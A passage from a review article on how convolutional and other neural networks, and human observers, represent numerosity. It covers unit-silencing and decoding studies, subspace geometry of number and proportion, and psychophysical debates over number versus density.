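Mistry and colleagues then silenced the units that had kept their preferred number, and accuracy did not fall. When they silenced all the other units in the last layer, accuracy fell to 25%, compared with 11% for guessing. They concluded that units tuned before number training are not an essential foundation for numerical cognition.

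The experiment doesn't support a conclusion this strong. By the stricter definition of selectivity, the units that kept their preferred number made up about 0.2% of the last layer, or roughly 50 of 25,000, so losing them could hardly have affected accuracy. Mistry and colleagues also silenced units only when testing the network, so the original units could have helped it learn quickly and then changed their tuning. To test this, researchers would have to silence the original units before number training and see whether the network learned more slowly than it did with an equal number of other units silenced.

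Training also changes the representation that researchers want to explain. Once most units have changed, their tuning shows what the network can learn from number labels, but not whether the original units responded to number, density or edge length. To find that out, researchers have to test the original units before training begins.

### Counting with successive glimpses

All these networks take in the whole image at once. Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, built a network that instead looks at a series of places in the image and keeps track of where it has looked. They wanted it to count unfamiliar objects without further training, as people can.

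The network takes 12 glimpses of an image that contains one to five copies of a letter. Each glimpse is sharp at the center and coarser toward the edges. One input stream carries the contents of the glimpse, and the other carries its horizontal and vertical position. A recurrent module, whose activity carries over from one glimpse to the next, combines the two streams. Its output goes to a layer of 36 units, one for each place where a letter can appear. Thompson and colleagues trained this layer to mark the places that contain letters. A final layer converts this map into a number.

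The position of a glimpse matters because the letters in an image are identical. If three glimpses each show a B, there may be three Bs, or only two if the network has looked at one of them twice. The contents of a glimpse also matter because it may land between two letters and include both.

Thompson and colleagues trained the network on the letters B, C, D and E and tested it on F, G, H and J at new brightness levels. In a harder version of the task, it also had to ignore up to two copies of the letter A. The table shows accuracy on the new letters and brightness levels. Chance accuracy is 20%.

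| Network | Counting all letters | Ignoring the letter A |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-stream network | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Without glimpse positions | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| Without glimpse contents | 80.4% | 42.1% |
| Without training on the map | 85.3% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 63.0% | 25.5% |
| Convolutional network with training on the map | 90.7% | 33.6% |

The convolutional network learned the task, scoring 99.9% on new images with familiar letters and brightness levels, but its method did not generalize to new letters. The dual-stream network's method did, and it comes close to counting in the strict sense because it assigns each letter to a place and derives the number from the occupied places.

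A separate program with access to every letter's location chooses where the network looks. It aims the glimpses near the letters and makes sure that each letter gets at least one, which is how the network could score 80.4% without receiving any information about what was in the image. The network learns to work out which glimpses belong to the same letter, but it does not have to find the letters.

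The convolutional network also reached 90.7% in the easier task with a single look at the whole image, so training on a map of locations provides much of the benefit there. The advantage of successive glimpses is much clearer when the network has to ignore the letter A. In that task, however, the test letters were not entirely new, because Thompson and colleagues had first trained the network's shape-recognition part on all the letters, including those in the test. Without that step, accuracy fell to 42.9%.

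All the letters were the same height and width, and Thompson and colleagues did not vary size or density independently of number. The evidence that this network counts separate items therefore comes from its design and from the effect of removing its inputs, not from controls for other visual cues.

Thompson and colleagues also tested 24 people on sets of three to six letters. Preventing people from moving their eyes reduced their accuracy by 16.6 percentage points when they had to ignore some letters and by 3.3 points when they counted them all, though the smaller drop was not significant. The network reproduced this pattern only if it still received the positions it would have looked at. They take these positions to represent covert attention, which people can shift without moving their eyes.

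Units in the recurrent module had many of the properties of number neurons. More of them preferred 1 or 5 than the numbers in between. Their average tuning curves were bell-shaped, grew wider as the preferred number increased, and fitted better on a logarithmic scale. Some units' responses rose or fell steadily over successive glimpses. Many units also responded most strongly to glimpses at particular locations, as cells in the parietal cortex do.

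Similar tuning curves appear in scrambled networks and in object classifiers, which have no record of the places they have counted. We therefore can't tell from a bell-shaped curve whether a network counts separate items or estimates from the whole image. Removing the glimpse positions is more informative, because it cuts the dual-stream network's accuracy by about half.

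## Silencing units and decoding whole layers

Thompson and colleagues learned what their counting network relied on by removing one of its inputs. Other researchers have applied the same strategy to number-selective units. Some silence the units and look for new mistakes, while others leave them out and measure how well a classifier can read number from the rest of the layer. The results so far suggest that a classifier can often read number without the selective units, and that a layer can carry plenty of information about number even when very few of its units pass the test for number selectivity.

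### Silencing the units tuned to zero

Nasr and Nieder silenced units as part of their study of zero. In their network trained on photographs, 3,939 units (10.5%) were number-selective when tested on images of zero to four dots, and a fifth of these responded most to the empty image. Before training, an average of 16.9% of units were selective across 100 sets of random weights, and a third of these responded most to the empty image. Zhang and Wu had also found more selective units in an untrained copy of a network than in the trained one.

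However, the untrained network's units were less reliable. The standard error of their average responses was 0.35, compared with 0.043 after training, and more of them preferred the smallest or largest number in the range.

For the silencing experiment, Nasr and Nieder trained a classifier to predict the number of dots from the responses of the trained network's selective units. It was right for 84.6% of new images, compared with 20% for guessing. They took all these images from pairs that another classifier had matched correctly, which probably made the task easier.

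They then set the activations of the zero-tuned units to zero and retested the same classifier, which became significantly worse at recognizing empty images. Silencing an equal number of randomly chosen units tuned to other numbers left this ability intact but impaired recognition of one to four dots. Silencing all the units tuned to any one of these numbers impaired recognition of that number.

Nasr and Nieder conclude that the zero-tuned units are functionally relevant. They were relevant to this classifier, which had learned to use their activity as evidence of an empty image. But the classifier received no input from the other 33,693 units, about 90% of the layer, so the experiment can't show whether those units carry the same information. Silencing the zero-tuned units might have had little effect on a classifier trained on the whole layer.

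Nasr and Nieder also didn't retrain the classifier after silencing the units, which alone can make a unit look indispensable. Suppose two units each respond with 0.8 to an empty image and 0.2 to any image with dots, and a classifier answers "empty" when their responses add up to more than 1. The sums are 1.6 and 0.4, so the classifier is always right. Silencing one unit lowers the sums to 0.8 and 0.2, and the classifier never answers "empty" again. The remaining unit still distinguishes the images perfectly, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 would make the classifier always right again.

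Silencing units without retraining therefore measures how much one classifier relies on them. Retraining the classifier on the remaining units tests whether they also carry the information. Neither method shows whether the original network uses the silenced units, because its only task is to name objects and Nasr and Nieder don't report how silencing affected object naming.

Researchers often compare a network with people by checking whether images that produce similar activity in the network are also ones that people treat as similar. This comparison usually weights every unit equally. In *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Truong, Noei and Karami (2024) instead pruned the network, keeping only the units most relevant to behavior. They found that number-selective units were not critical to how the population as a whole represented number. This result concerns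 the match between two patterns of similarity, so it complements evidence from silencing.

### Number in photographs

Units selected with dot arrays may matter less when the network sees the kind of image it was trained on. In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023) looked for number in photographs from COCO, a collection in which each common object has a hand-drawn box around it. They showed a trained AlexNet thousands of photographs with one to seven boxed objects and recorded its output layer, which has one unit for each of 1,000 object categories.

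As the number of objects grew, the average response in this layer increased relative to the strongest response, and the responses varied less from photograph to photograph. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they combined one to seven pictures into a mosaic, but an untrained AlexNet didn't show it.

They then picked out the units whose average response rose at every step from one object to seven (48 units) or fell at every step (13 units). If the responses didn't depend on number, only about 0.4 of 1,000 units would show either pattern by chance, far fewer than the 61 found. A small network trained on these units could judge which of two new photographs contained more objects, and it was right 72% of the time when the photographs differed by three objects.

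This is a distributed code, in which the information lies in the combined activity of many units instead of in a few specialized ones. The 61 units are not number-selective in the usual sense, because they are monotonic and Wu and colleagues didn't require their responses to be independent of other properties of the photographs.

A photograph of one dog activates the "dog" unit much more than the other units, whereas a photograph of seven objects moderately activates the units for many categories. The layer's overall activity may therefore reflect the classifier's uncertainty, which would normally increase with the number of objects but could also increase with clutter.

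Wu and colleagues altered the photographs to find out what the code depends on. Accuracy at a difference of three fell from 72% to 66% when they painted everything except the objects black. It fell further but stayed above chance when they painted only the objects black, so some of the information came from the surroundings. Street scenes, for example, may usually contain more objects than portraits.

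The most informative version replaced the objects with patches of white noise on a black background. The photographs still contained one to seven clearly separate patches, but the small network could no longer identify which had more. A system that had learned to count separate things should have succeeded. Its failure suggests that the code depends on recognizable content, although it could also be because the network's training included no patches of noise.

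Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, used photorealistic computer-generated scenes to vary the objects and background. In convolutional networks trained to recognize objects, they could decode number from activity across many units even when the objects and scenes changed. Untrained networks failed to discriminate the numbers and seemed to encode summary statistics of the whole scene, perhaps reflecting its texture and contrast, rather than the number of objects.

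The finding weakens the case for an untrained network as a model of newborn number sense. Kim and colleagues' scrambled AlexNet was tested on dot arrays, which show simple, identical-looking items on an empty background. Total contrast predicts number much better in these images than in a scene with a patterned carpet.

*CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) reports that Chapalain and colleagues could not decode number from the realistic scenes better than chance using units selected with dot arrays. When Chapalain and colleagues excluded the number-selective units from an object-trained network, decoding improved.

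The best possible classifier could already ignore unhelpful units, so the improvement from removing them must come from how real classifiers learn. A classifier trained on a limited set of scenes gives weight to any unit that happens to vary with number in those scenes. If a unit follows edge length, its relation to number changes when textured objects replace smooth ones, and the weight causes errors. Excluding such units removes those errors. This explanation fits the result, but others are possible.

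The exclusion result is better evidence than Nasr and Nieder's silencing experiment that a network can carry information about number without the units that pass the dot test. Other units may still be selective for number in realistic scenes.

### How units that fail the test can carry number together

A unit can fail the test because its response to number is too weak to detect. Suppose each of $n$ units changes its response by $s$ between two numbers, while its response also varies by $\sigma$ from image to image. If these variations are independent, the sum of the responses changes by $ns$ but varies by only $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. The ratio of signal to variation is

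$$\frac{ns}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

so 400 units with a ratio of 0.1 together match one unit with a ratio of 2. Real units share filters and inputs, so their variations are not independent and the benefit is smaller, but a layer has tens of thousands of them.

A unit can also fail because it responds to something besides number. If one unit's response is number plus total area and another's is number minus total area, both fail, but their sum depends on number alone. Stoianov and Zorzi's network does something similar when it combines signals for edge length and total area.

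Whether units are number-selective matters more for decoding in monkeys than in the networks. Seidler and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings from 246 cells in the ventral intraparietal area while the monkey waited to make one to five movements. It identified the planned number 66.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was substantially higher with the number-selective cells alone than with the unselective cells alone.

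Part of the difference may come from sample size. With a couple of hundred cells, weak contributions have little chance to add up, and all the unselective cells in the area might do much better than the few the electrodes reached. The monkeys had also trained on this task for a long time. The tuning of individual units can matter in networks trained on number too. Creatore and colleagues traced the difference between exact and approximate answers to how specific the unit responses were in the last hidden layer.

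### Three networks tested on 16,000 images

Zhang and Wu had found no selective units in a network trained on photographs and tested on images of dots. Brandes and colleagues wanted to know whether the difference between the training and test images explained this result. They made new images of everyday things, such as bottles, milk cartons and donuts, in the sixteen numerosities Nasr and colleagues had used. They trained networks of a similar design to name the object (ObjNet), the number (NumNet) or both (MultiTaskNet).

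The test images came in three sets. In one, familiar objects got smaller as their number increased, which kept the total area constant. The second contained familiar objects without this adjustment, and the third contained ten kinds of object that the networks had never seen. Brandes and colleagues applied the usual test for number selectivity with 16,000 images, 1,000 for each number.

Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 147 (0.39%) passed the test for number selectivity in ObjNet, 71 (0.19%) in MultiTaskNet and 19 (0.05%) in NumNet. Brandes and colleagues could decode number only poorly from any layer of ObjNet, whereas NumNet named numbers well despite having the fewest selective units. One would expect the opposite order if selective units carried the networks' number information.

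They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing a number and giving it as an answer too often. On familiar objects with constant total area, NumNet scored 0.64 and MultiTaskNet 0.69. Random guessing among sixteen numbers would score about 0.06. Both networks did nearly as well when object sizes weren't adjusted to keep total area constant. They did worse on unfamiliar objects, especially when there were 6 to 20 of them, but their average scores across all three test sets were 0.57 and 0.59.

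The transfer between the two sets of familiar objects suggests that the network did not rely on object size or total area alone. Object size decreased with number in one set and total area increased with number in the other, so a network that used only one of these cues should have failed when the images changed. But the images did not vary spacing separately from number, so the network could still have used density.

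All 19 of NumNet's selective units preferred 28 or 30, and most preferred 30, but NumNet was best at naming small numbers. Units whose responses rise up to 30 could still help distinguish 2 from 4, but 19 such units seem unlikely to account for NumNet's performance. Brandes and colleagues did not test this by silencing them.

All three shares are below the 1% expected by chance because, with so many images, even a tiny difference between the image sets disqualifies a unit. This also explains Zhang and Wu's zero. In this experiment, a unit also has to respond to unfamiliar objects just as it does to bottles. NumNet may contain thousands of units that respond mainly to number and slightly to the type of object. The experiment shows that a network can judge number when almost no units pass a very strict test, but it doesn't show that the individual units are insensitive to number.

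### Why one object-trained network carried number and another did not

Chapalain and colleagues decoded number from object-trained networks, while Brandes and colleagues largely failed to do so with ObjNet. Brandes and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own task was harder. They used sixteen closely spaced numbers, whereas Chapalain and colleagues used six widely spaced ones.

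The set of possible answers can greatly affect how often an estimator is right, even if its precision stays the same. For example, suppose an estimator follows Weber's law, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a natural-log scale (roughly 25% of the number), and always gives the nearest available answer on that scale. With six numbers that each double the one before, it is right 86% of the time. With the sixteen numbers that Brandes and colleagues used, it is right 36% of the time, because it has to distinguish numbers as close as 28 and 30.

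The calculation also explains why NumNet and MultiTaskNet, in the results of Brandes and colleagues, got worse as the number increased but recovered at the two largest numbers. The imaginary estimator names 28 correctly 11% of the time and 30 correctly 55% of the time, because an estimate that is too high can't lead to a wrong answer when 30 is the largest option.

Task difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even 36% is six times better than guessing. ObjNet's training probably also contributed. Its training images contained one to thirty copies of an object, and the correct answer for one bottle was the same as for thirty, so training directly favored discarding number. Training on ordinary photographs favors this less, because the same object rarely appears in such different quantities. Decoding the six-number task from ObjNet, or the sixteen-number task from the networks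 that Chapalain and colleagues used, would show how much each factor matters.

### Number and proportion in the same images

Cho and colleagues asked what training on photographs adds if untrained networks already have number-selective units. They compared 20 trained and 20 untrained copies of AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, 7.7% of units passed the test for number selectivity before training and 5.7% after it, but tuning was sharper in the trained copies.

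A classifier was trained on the responses of 256 number-selective units to judge which of two dot arrays contained more dots. It was right 84.5% of the time with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one. When the colors of the dots and background changed, the trained network's advantage was at most 6.4 percentage points.

For a harder test, Cho and colleagues used images that mixed white and black dots on the same background, and the classifier had to choose the image with the higher proportion of white dots. If one image has 6 white dots out of 12 and the other has 4 out of 6, the second has the higher proportion but fewer white dots, so a classifier that relies on the number of white dots will choose the wrong image. They adapted this conflict from an experiment by Hamamouche and Cordes on children aged three to nine, in which the younger children performed near chance when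 count and proportion conflicted.

The table shows accuracy with AlexNet. The classifier used only selective units in the first row and the whole layer in the others.

| Task | Other cue | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which image has more dots? | – | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Which has more dots, when they differ by one? | Proportion agrees | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| Which has more dots, when they differ by one? | Proportion conflicts | 58.4% | 68.1% |
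| Which has the higher proportion of white dots? | White-dot count agrees | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Which has the higher proportion of white dots? | White-dot count conflicts | 49.9% | 60.6% |

For judgments of proportion, training made little difference when the cues agreed and added about 11 points when they conflicted. In the untrained network, the number of white dots influenced the classifier's choices, which raised accuracy when the cues agreed and lowered it to 49.9% when they conflicted. The 49.9% wasn't the result of guessing, which would have scored about 50% in both cases.

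In judgments of number, by contrast, proportion hardly affected the untrained network, which scored 57.4% when proportion agreed and 58.4% when it conflicted. Training raised accuracy by 14 points when proportion agreed and 10 when it conflicted, so it made number judgments more precise but not more resistant to a misleading proportion. The main result of 49.9% against 60.6% is about judgments of proportion, and is not evidence that untrained networks become worse at judging number when proportion conflicts.

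The near tie in the first row also doesn't hold for every network design. Cho and colleagues tested eleven designs besides AlexNet, including several recent ones, with classifiers that used the whole layer. Across all twelve, accuracy at choosing the image with more dots ranged from 59% to 97% in the untrained networks and from 95% to 98% in the trained ones. When the classifiers had to name the exact number, seven of the twelve untrained networks did worse than always giving the middle answer would. Ten of the designs had only one network in each condition, but the result agrees with the failure of untrained networks on realistic scenes. AlexNet, the usual choice in studies of untrained number sense, is one of the designs that represent number well without training.

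### The angle between number and proportion

To explain these differences, Cho and colleagues examined how each layer arranges the two quantities. The responses of AlexNet's 43,264 units to an image give the coordinates of a point in a 43,264-dimensional space. Averaging the points for all images with the same number of dots, whatever their proportion, gives 30 points, one for each number.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, then gives the numerosity subspace. In AlexNet, this subspace is a line, and the same procedure for proportion gives a plane. In the other networks, both subspaces have two dimensions.

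The angle between the subspaces, $\theta$, measures how separately the layer represents the two quantities. At 0°, the number line lies within the proportion plane, so activity that changes with number looks like activity that changes with proportion. At 90°, movement along the number line has no component in the proportion plane. For AlexNet, the angle was 5.8° before training and 31.6° after.

Removing all variation within the proportion plane shortens the number signal to $\sin\theta$ of its original length, which is 0.10 for the untrained network and 0.52 for the trained one. A classifier that relied on the number line alone would therefore lose 90% of its signal in the untrained network and 48% in the trained one.

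Cho and colleagues did this experiment with classifiers trained on the whole layer and not retrained afterward. Removing the proportion plane increased the average error in naming the number from 1.85 to 5.07 dots in the untrained AlexNet and from 1.27 to 3.24 in the trained one. Removing the number line impaired naming the proportion slightly more in the trained network than in the untrained one, so training didn't make the two quantities more independent in every respect.

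Overlap is a separate measure. It shows how easily the layer confuses individual combinations of number and proportion, given that different images with the same combination produce different responses. For two combinations whose responses have the same spread $\sigma$ and whose averages are a distance $d$ apart along one dimension, it is

$$\text{overlap} = e^{-d^2/8\sigma^2}$$

which gives 1 if the averages coincide, 0.61 if they are two standard deviations apart and 0.14 if they are four apart. Averaged over all pairs of the 495 combinations, overlap in AlexNet fell from 0.28 before training to 0.08 after it.

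Training widened the angle and reduced the overlap in all twelve designs, but by different amounts. The angle grew from 1.7° to 39.8° in PoolFormer, but only from 18.1° to 18.8° in UniCL, the image encoder of a CLIP-type model.

These results don't separate number from density. Turning a black dot white changes the proportion but not how closely the dots lie together, so a layer that represented density instead of number could also have a wide angle between density and proportion. However, Cho and colleagues found the same geometric changes within each image set that controlled dot size, total area or the extent of the array. Their number classifier also remained more accurate with trained networks when total area decreased as number increased, so total area is an unlikely explanation.

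### Editing the geometry

Cho and colleagues then changed the angle and the overlap directly in the trained networks' activity, without changing the images or weights. They smoothly rotated and stretched the responses to change the angle by up to 15° in either direction while keeping the overlap nearly constant. After each edit, they trained new classifiers for number and proportion and repeated the removal experiment.

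Widening the angle reduced the accuracy lost from removing the other quantity's subspace, and narrowing it increased the loss. Accuracy before the removal hardly changed. A classifier can therefore read number accurately from a layer in which number and proportion are closely entangled, so high accuracy doesn't show that the layer represents them independently.

To change the overlap, they moved each response closer to or further from the average for its combination of number and proportion:

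$$x^{(a)} = x + (a-1)\,QQ^{\top}(x-\mu_c)$$

Here $x$ is the response to an image, $\mu_c$ is the average for that image's combination, and $QQ^{\top}$ restricts the edit to the dimensions that contain the two subspaces. Setting $a$ to 0.5 halves the scatter, and setting it to 2 doubles it. The edit doesn't move the averages, so the angle stays the same. Halving the scatter reduces overlap as much as doubling the distance between averages would, from 0.61 to 0.14 in the example above. Greater overlap lowered accuracy and increased the damage from removing the other subspace.

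These edits confirm that the two measures capture different things, but both main results were largely predictable. The damage from removing a subspace depends on how much of the other quantity's signal lies in it, which is nearly what the angle measures. The overlap edit uses the correct labels of the test images, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge, so reducing the scatter pulls every response toward the average for the right answer, which should improve accuracy.

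Cho and colleagues meant the edits to explain performance under conflict, but they did not repeat the conflict comparisons on the edited activity. The evidence linking geometry to that performance therefore comes from comparisons between different networks, in which those with less overlap tended to do better when the quantities conflicted.

Results were more mixed for versions of AlexNet trained in other ways. Training without category labels, or on computer-generated patterns instead of photographs, widened the angle and reduced the overlap. Training on photographs with randomly shuffled labels narrowed the angle to 1.8° and increased the overlap to 0.57. The patterns with the richest structure produced the widest angle (58.3°) and the least overlap (0.05), but the network trained on them scored 59.6% on proportion when the white-dot count conflicted with it, no better than the ordinary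 trained network's 60.6%.

A network trained on pure noise scored 72.5% on the same pairs, with an angle of only 1.6° and far more overlap than the ordinary trained network. Cho and colleagues couldn't explain this exception. The network scored 52.3% when the cues agreed, so the classifier may have been biased toward images with fewer white dots. That bias would raise its score on conflicting pairs without making it any better at judging proportion.

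## Number or density: experiments that separate the cues

Most images used to search for number-selective units, including those Cho and colleagues used, don't separate number from density. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1990s over whether people perceive number itself or derive it from density or texture, and some of their methods work equally well on networks.

### What each control leaves uncontrolled

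Suppose an experimenter draws $N$ equal dots with a fixed total area $A$. Each dot has an area of $A/N$ and therefore a radius of $\sqrt{A/\pi N}$, so the total edge length is

$$E = N \cdot 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{A}{\pi N}} = 2\sqrt{\pi A N}$$

When total dot area is held constant, going from 4 dots to 16 doubles the total edge length. A unit that only sums edge length can therefore rank the numbers correctly.

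Holding total edge length constant creates the opposite problem, because the dots have to shrink so much that their total area falls. The table shows how each property changes when the number of dots goes from 4 to 16 in a region of fixed size.

| Held constant | Dot radius | Total area | Total edge length | Dots per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot size | ×1 | ×4 | ×4 | ×4 |
| Total area | ×½ | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 |
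| Total edge length | ×¼ | ×¼ | ×1 | ×4 |

A unit that responds to edge length would rank the numbers correctly in the first two kinds of image but respond equally to both numbers in the third. A unit that responds to dot density would rank them correctly in all three, unless the region containing the dots grew with their number.

A system that multiplied density by region area would always get the number right if it measured both accurately, so no choice of images can rule this method out. Only errors could show that a system uses it, since a mistake about density or area would carry over into the estimate of number.

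### Texture accounts of human judgments

Dakin and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people judge both number and density by comparing the fine detail in an image with its coarse structure. Morgan, Raphael and colleagues (2014) tested an even simpler model in *A texture-processing model of the ‘visual sense of number’*. It measures contrast with small filters that respond to edges and chooses the image with the higher total, since more objects mean more contour.

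One study compared a model with people who had to tell a set of 64 dots from a larger or smaller one. When all the dots were equally blurred, the model could detect a difference of less than 1%, while the best people needed almost 10% and the worst needed 35%. When the two sets differed in blur, the model needed a difference of 38%, more than the average person, who needed 28% in the hardest condition.

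Morgan and colleagues then corrected the model's output for blur, which brought it below 8%. But the corrected model first isolates single dots to measure the blur, and a texture account is attractive mainly because it avoids that step.

In a further experiment, Morgan and colleagues also varied the contrast of the dots. This hardly affected people but made the task impossible for the model until the researchers compressed the range of contrasts. The experiments show that fine-scale contrast contains more than enough information to explain how well people do. They are weaker evidence that people use it, because without that compression the model fails on images that people can still judge.

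### Adaptation to number or to density

Looking at something for a while can change how the next thing looks, an effect called adaptation. In *Texture Density Adaptation And The Perceived Numerosity And Distribution Of Texture* (1995), Durgin had people look at dense fields of dots and then judge fields of 20 to 320 dots. The later fields looked less dense regardless of how many dots they had, but they looked markedly less numerous only when they had many.

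Burr and Ross (2008), in *A Visual Sense of Number*, argued that people adapt to number itself. In one example, after an observer had looked at a patch of 400 dots, about 100 dots in the same place looked as numerous as 30 dots elsewhere. Adapting to a small number had the opposite effect, and adapting to 50 dots did not change how 50 dots looked.

To test whether people had adapted to the area that the dots covered, Burr and Ross made each adapting dot seven times as large as a test dot. If covered area mattered, the number of adapting dots that left the perceived number of 50 test dots unchanged should have dropped to 7, but it didn't. But the adapting and test dots were spread over circles of the same size, so this experiment could not separate number from dots per unit of area.

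Durgin (2008), in *Texture Density Adaptation And Visual Number Revisited*, objected that adapting to a wide, sparse array had less effect than adapting to a dense array of the same extent as the test. Burr and Ross replied that adaptation is local, so only the adapting dots in the same place as the test should count (recounted in Burr, 2026, *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?*). Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether people adapt to number or density, because within a fixed patch the two are proportional.

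Burr cites a stronger test by Adriano and Velde, who had people adapt to illusory dots, which appear where surrounding lines end. These patterns share no spatial frequencies with ordinary dots, yet adapting to one kind changed the apparent number of the other. This makes it unlikely that people adapt to a particular texture, though they could still adapt to the density of the dots they perceive.

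*Psychophysical evidence for the number sense* (Burr, Anobile and Arrighi, 2018) reports that adaptation also occurs across the senses. After tapping a finger quickly, people see fewer dots in a later array. Visual texture can't explain this, but fast and slow tapping differ in rate, which is density in time.

Researchers still disagree about whether people adapt to number. Durgin (2025), in *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity*, varied the size, number and density of the adapting array separately and concluded that density adaptation is a primary source of most of the striking effects. Yousif and colleagues also doubt that people adapt to number. Their "old news" theory predicts an effect only when test dots appear where earlier dots had been. Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2024), in *Number Adaptation*, reply that the effects this theory predicts are far too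 small, and Burr reports that adaptation still occurs when the dots wander at random.

### Precision at low and high densities

If people estimate number by multiplying density by area, the pattern of their errors should reflect this. Anobile, Cicchini and Burr (2014), in *Separate mechanisms for perception of numerosity and density*, measured the smallest difference in number that six people, including two of the paper's authors, could detect between two patches of dots. In sparse patches, this difference was a constant percentage of the number, about 18%, as Weber's law predicts. Above roughly 0.25 dots per square degree of visual angle, the difference increased only with the square root of the number, so the percentage fell.

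For patches of a given size, their version of the density-times-area account predicts a proportional error of

$$w = a + \frac{b}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $a$ comes from misjudging area and $b/\sqrt{N}$ from misjudging density. The error should therefore fall at first and then level off, but they found a level stretch followed by a fall. The prediction depends on their assumption that density errors grow with the square root of number, which they supported with a simulation of dot spacing.

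People also compared patches of different sizes, so they could not judge number from density alone. The proportional error for number was about 0.15 with both 6 and 64 dots. For density it was about 0.3 with 6 dots and 0.08 with 64.

With 6 dots, people were about twice as precise about number as about density. This is hard to explain if they calculate number from density, because multiplying density by an uncertain area should add error. The density account could still hold if people estimate density well but have little practice reporting it. With 64 dots, density judgments were more precise than number judgments, which fits either account.

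In *Spontaneous perception of numerosity in humans*, Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2016) showed people three arrays of dots and asked which was the odd one out, without telling them what to judge. Two arrays had 24 dots, and the third differed in density, area or both. People were six times as sensitive to changes that altered the number of dots as to changes in density and area that kept the number constant. When the standard arrays had 128 dots, they were only 1.8 times as sensitive. If all the dots are the same size, though, total edge length is proportional to number, so this method can't distinguish sensitivity to one from sensitivity to the other.

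When Cicchini and colleagues explicitly asked participants to judge area or density, the answers shifted toward number, by 53% for area and 78% for density. Answers about number shifted toward area by only about 17%.

Negen (2025), in *Number blindness in human vision*, reached the opposite conclusion about which quantity is basic. Participants chose the larger of two squares. In some trials the squares were empty, and in others they contained dots in proportion to their area, so the larger square always had more. If people estimate number independently of area, the dots give them additional evidence about which square is larger and should improve their choices. If they derive number from density and area, an error about area also affects their estimate of number, so the dots should not help.

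The dots did not help in either of two experiments, with 82 and 122 participants. In the first, the average Weber fraction was 0.074 for empty squares and 0.083 with dots, whereas ideal use of both cues would have reduced it to 0.061. People did better when the larger square was also brighter, so a cue other than area could influence their judgments.

However, independent cues help only if people weight them well. In the same experiment, the Weber fraction for judging number alone was 0.132. If a person simply averaged two independent estimates with these errors, the result would have a Weber fraction of

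$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.074^2 + 0.132^2} \approx 0.076$$

which is no better than judging area alone. Giving number somewhat more than half the weight would produce the 0.083 that Negen measured. The result could therefore come from people paying too much attention to number, much as they did in the area judgments of Cicchini and colleagues.

Both sides accept that density matters in crowded displays. Burr and his colleagues think people switch to judging texture when the items are too close together to tell apart, and Durgin's original results also showed that density had a stronger influence on large sets. For sparse displays, the evidence favors the view that people perceive number without first working out density, but it doesn't rule out that they calculate number from density and area.

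### Splitting dot arrays into number, size and spacing

As Leibovich and Henik objected, holding cues constant one at a time doesn't stop people from combining them. In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) made sure that no single visual property predicted number, but the dots' visual properties still influenced people's estimates. In 2015, DeWind and colleagues introduced the alternative of varying everything and measuring how much each property contributes.

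Their method describes any array of equal dots with three quantities that an experimenter can vary independently. They are number and the same "size" (dot area times total area) and "spacing" (region area times region area per dot) that Park and Huber used for their filter network. A regression then finds the weights that best predict an observer's choices between pairs of images:

$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_N\log_2\frac{N_2}{N_1} + \beta_{Sz}\log_2\frac{Sz_2}{Sz_1} + \beta_{Sp}\log_2\frac{Sp_2}{Sp_1}$$

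The higher $S$ is, the more likely the observer is to choose image 2 as the one with more dots. The constant $\beta_0$ accounts for any bias toward one side.

Take an invented pair in which image 1 has 8 large dots close together and image 2 has 16 small dots spread out.

| Property | Image 1 | Image 2 | Ratio | $\log_2$ of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dots | 8 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Dot radius | 12 pixels | 3 pixels | ¼ | −2 |
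| Region radius | 60 pixels | 120 pixels | 2 | 1 |
| Total edge length | 603 pixels | 302 pixels | ½ | −1 |
| Dots per unit of area | – | – | ½ | −1 |
| "Size" | – | – | 1/128 | −7 |
| "Spacing" | – | – | 8 | 3 |

An observer who follows number alone has weights of 1, 0 and 0 for number, "size" and "spacing". For this pair, $S$ is 1, so the observer correctly favors image 2. An observer who follows total edge length has weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so $S = 0.75 - 1.75 = -1$ and the observer wrongly favors image 1. An observer who follows density has weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so $S = 0.5 - 1.5 = -1$ and the observer also wrongly favors image 1.

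The second and third observers make the same choice on this pair, but their choices differ over many pairs, and the regression recovers each observer's weights. The sign of the "spacing" weight is especially useful because it is negative for an observer who follows density and positive for one who favors dots spread over a larger region.

DeWind and Brannon (2016), in *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments*, applied the model to data from two common sets of test images. People's accuracy on one set had not significantly predicted their accuracy on the other, but the measures from the model depended less on the choice of images.

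### People and networks on the same images

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) gave this test to 40 people and 144 deep belief networks in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, the preprint of their 2020 study. The networks, like Stoianov and Zorzi's, had learned only to reproduce dot images. A linear classifier then learned to use each network's activity to choose the image with more dots. The researchers tested every network after one pass through the training images and again after 200 passes.

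The three weights define a direction in space, so the researchers could measure the angle between an observer's direction and that of each cue. A smaller angle means a closer match. The directions of number and total edge length are only 18° apart, so edge length is the hardest of these cues to rule out. Density and total area are each 45° from number.

| Observers | Angle to number | Angle to total edge length |
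|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after 1 pass | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |
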